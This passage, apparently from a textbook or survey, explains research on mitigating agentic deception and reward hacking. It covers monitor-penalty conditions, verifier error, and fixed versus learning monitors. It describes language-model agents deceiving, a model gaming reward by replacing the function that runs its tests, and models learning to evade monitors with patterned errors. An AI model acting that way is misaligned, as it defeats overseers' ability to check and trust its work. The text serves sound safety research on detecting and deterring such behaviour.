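Designers who can keep a fuller record of an agent's behavior can add penalties based on it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents whose reward depends mainly on the final result. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of each run and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier then checks this claim against the record.

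The monitor earns $c$ for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and $-c$ for anything else, including a false accusation. The agent receives its usual reward minus $\lambda$ times the monitor's score. The monitor learns alongside the agent but faster, so the agent always faces a monitor adapted to its current behaviour.

With a perfect verifier, and provided that some best policy is honest, Li and colleagues prove that the agent will be honest at equilibrium if every deceptive policy $\pi$ satisfies

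$$\text{expected penalty} > \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big] - \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is an honest best policy. The right side is how much more the evaluation overstates the deceptive policy than the honest one, which is the quantity in the inequality of Lang and colleagues. For the concealed defection in the two-action example, it is 0.72. With $c = 1$ and a monitor that exposes every concealed defection, $\lambda$ must therefore exceed 0.72. In fact, any penalty above 0.22 would deter it, since that is its lead over cooperation in the score. The condition also includes the true loss of 0.50, so it is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

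The verifier may make mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which its average score for any claim differs from the correct score. If $\varepsilon$ is below $c/2$, a correct report still scores higher on average than an incorrect one. With $c = 1$, for example, a correct report that nothing is wrong scores at least $-\varepsilon$ on average, and a false accusation scores at most $-1+\varepsilon$, so the correct report scores higher as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

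The penalty then has to be larger, because a real deception may score too low and an honest run too high. If the deceptive policy never produces the same runs as the honest one, the guaranteed difference in score is $1 - 2\varepsilon$:

| Verifier error $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed difference in score | Weight $\lambda$ needed to offset 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.60 |

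With an error of 0.4 and a weight of 3.6, an honest run could incur an average penalty of up to 1.44. If honest work leads to more false findings on difficult tasks than on easy ones, the agent has a reason to avoid difficult tasks.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Compared with the strongest alternative on each, it reduced deception by 26.0% in role-playing and raised success without deception by 15.3% in question answering with a search tool and by 39.8% in a simulated online shop. The gains persisted when the monitor was a notably weaker model than the agent. The agents had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these results do not establish that the method would work for the strongest current systems.

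### Monitors that stay fixed

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests monitors that do not learn during training. Its main task gave a 4-billion-parameter model 3 points for code that passed a set of tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could also earn the points by replacing the function that runs the tests. Each condition had ten training runs.

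Most runs still ended in reward hacking when training applied a simple penalty each time the monitor detected a hack. Simulated monitors, made by randomly changing some of the correct labels, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, even when the simulated ones were right only 70% or 90% of the time. Random errors reduce the average penalty for every hack equally, as when training records every cost with the same probability. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, so a model can learn to evade it during training, especially when penalties are frequent or heavy.

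Wong and colleagues explain why the simulated monitors succeed with a comparison similar to Li and colleagues' condition. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, given that the model solves about 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly penalises one correct solution in ten. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average, even though the monitor misses some hacks.

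The comparison also suggests that reward hacking can be reduced without changing the monitor, by making honest work earn more reward. Including easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor. In two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies, better-designed monitors in some cases brought hacking down to its level before training.

The two papers used different tasks, so their results do not settle whether a learning monitor is better than a carefully designed fixed one. But the fixed monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training. Designers who rely on Li and colleagues' condition should therefore measure the expected penalty on the agent's latest behaviour, since a weight that was sufficient at the start may not be later.

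### What each method assumes about the unobserved cost

The methods require different kinds of knowledge about a cost that the reward omits. The table shows how they apply to the transmitter whose discards return no time stamp and to the health app whose users tire of messages.

| Method | To prevent harmful discards | To prevent tiring the users |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon with approval | The overseer must expect discards to do harm | The overseer must judge when another message would be too many |
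| Staying near a trusted policy | The trusted policy must discard few packets, but some | The trusted policy must rarely send too many messages, but sometimes |
| Repairing the proxy | People must see the discards in the runs they compare | People must recognise tiredness in the runs they compare |
| Verified penalties | The full record must include discards | The full record must contain evidence of tiredness |

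Only the first method can work for a cost that nobody has recorded, because a forecast can be based on general knowledge. The designers of Oralytics used such knowledge to set limits on messages when they had no data on how users tire. The method's weakness is that the overseer must not use observed outcomes to correct the approval of individual actions, so a mistaken belief about the harm may persist.

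Staying near a trusted policy requires less knowledge of the cost, but setting the penalty still requires the correlation $r$, which depends on the true reward. Designers who have never measured that reward, even on a small sample, can only guess $r$. If they guess too high, the penalty is too weak and the guarantee no longer holds.

The last two methods can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, if it leaves evidence. For the transmitter, a log of discards may be enough. For the health app, even a complete record of messages and brushing may not show whether a user is tired of messages or on holiday, and a more careful verifier would not change that.
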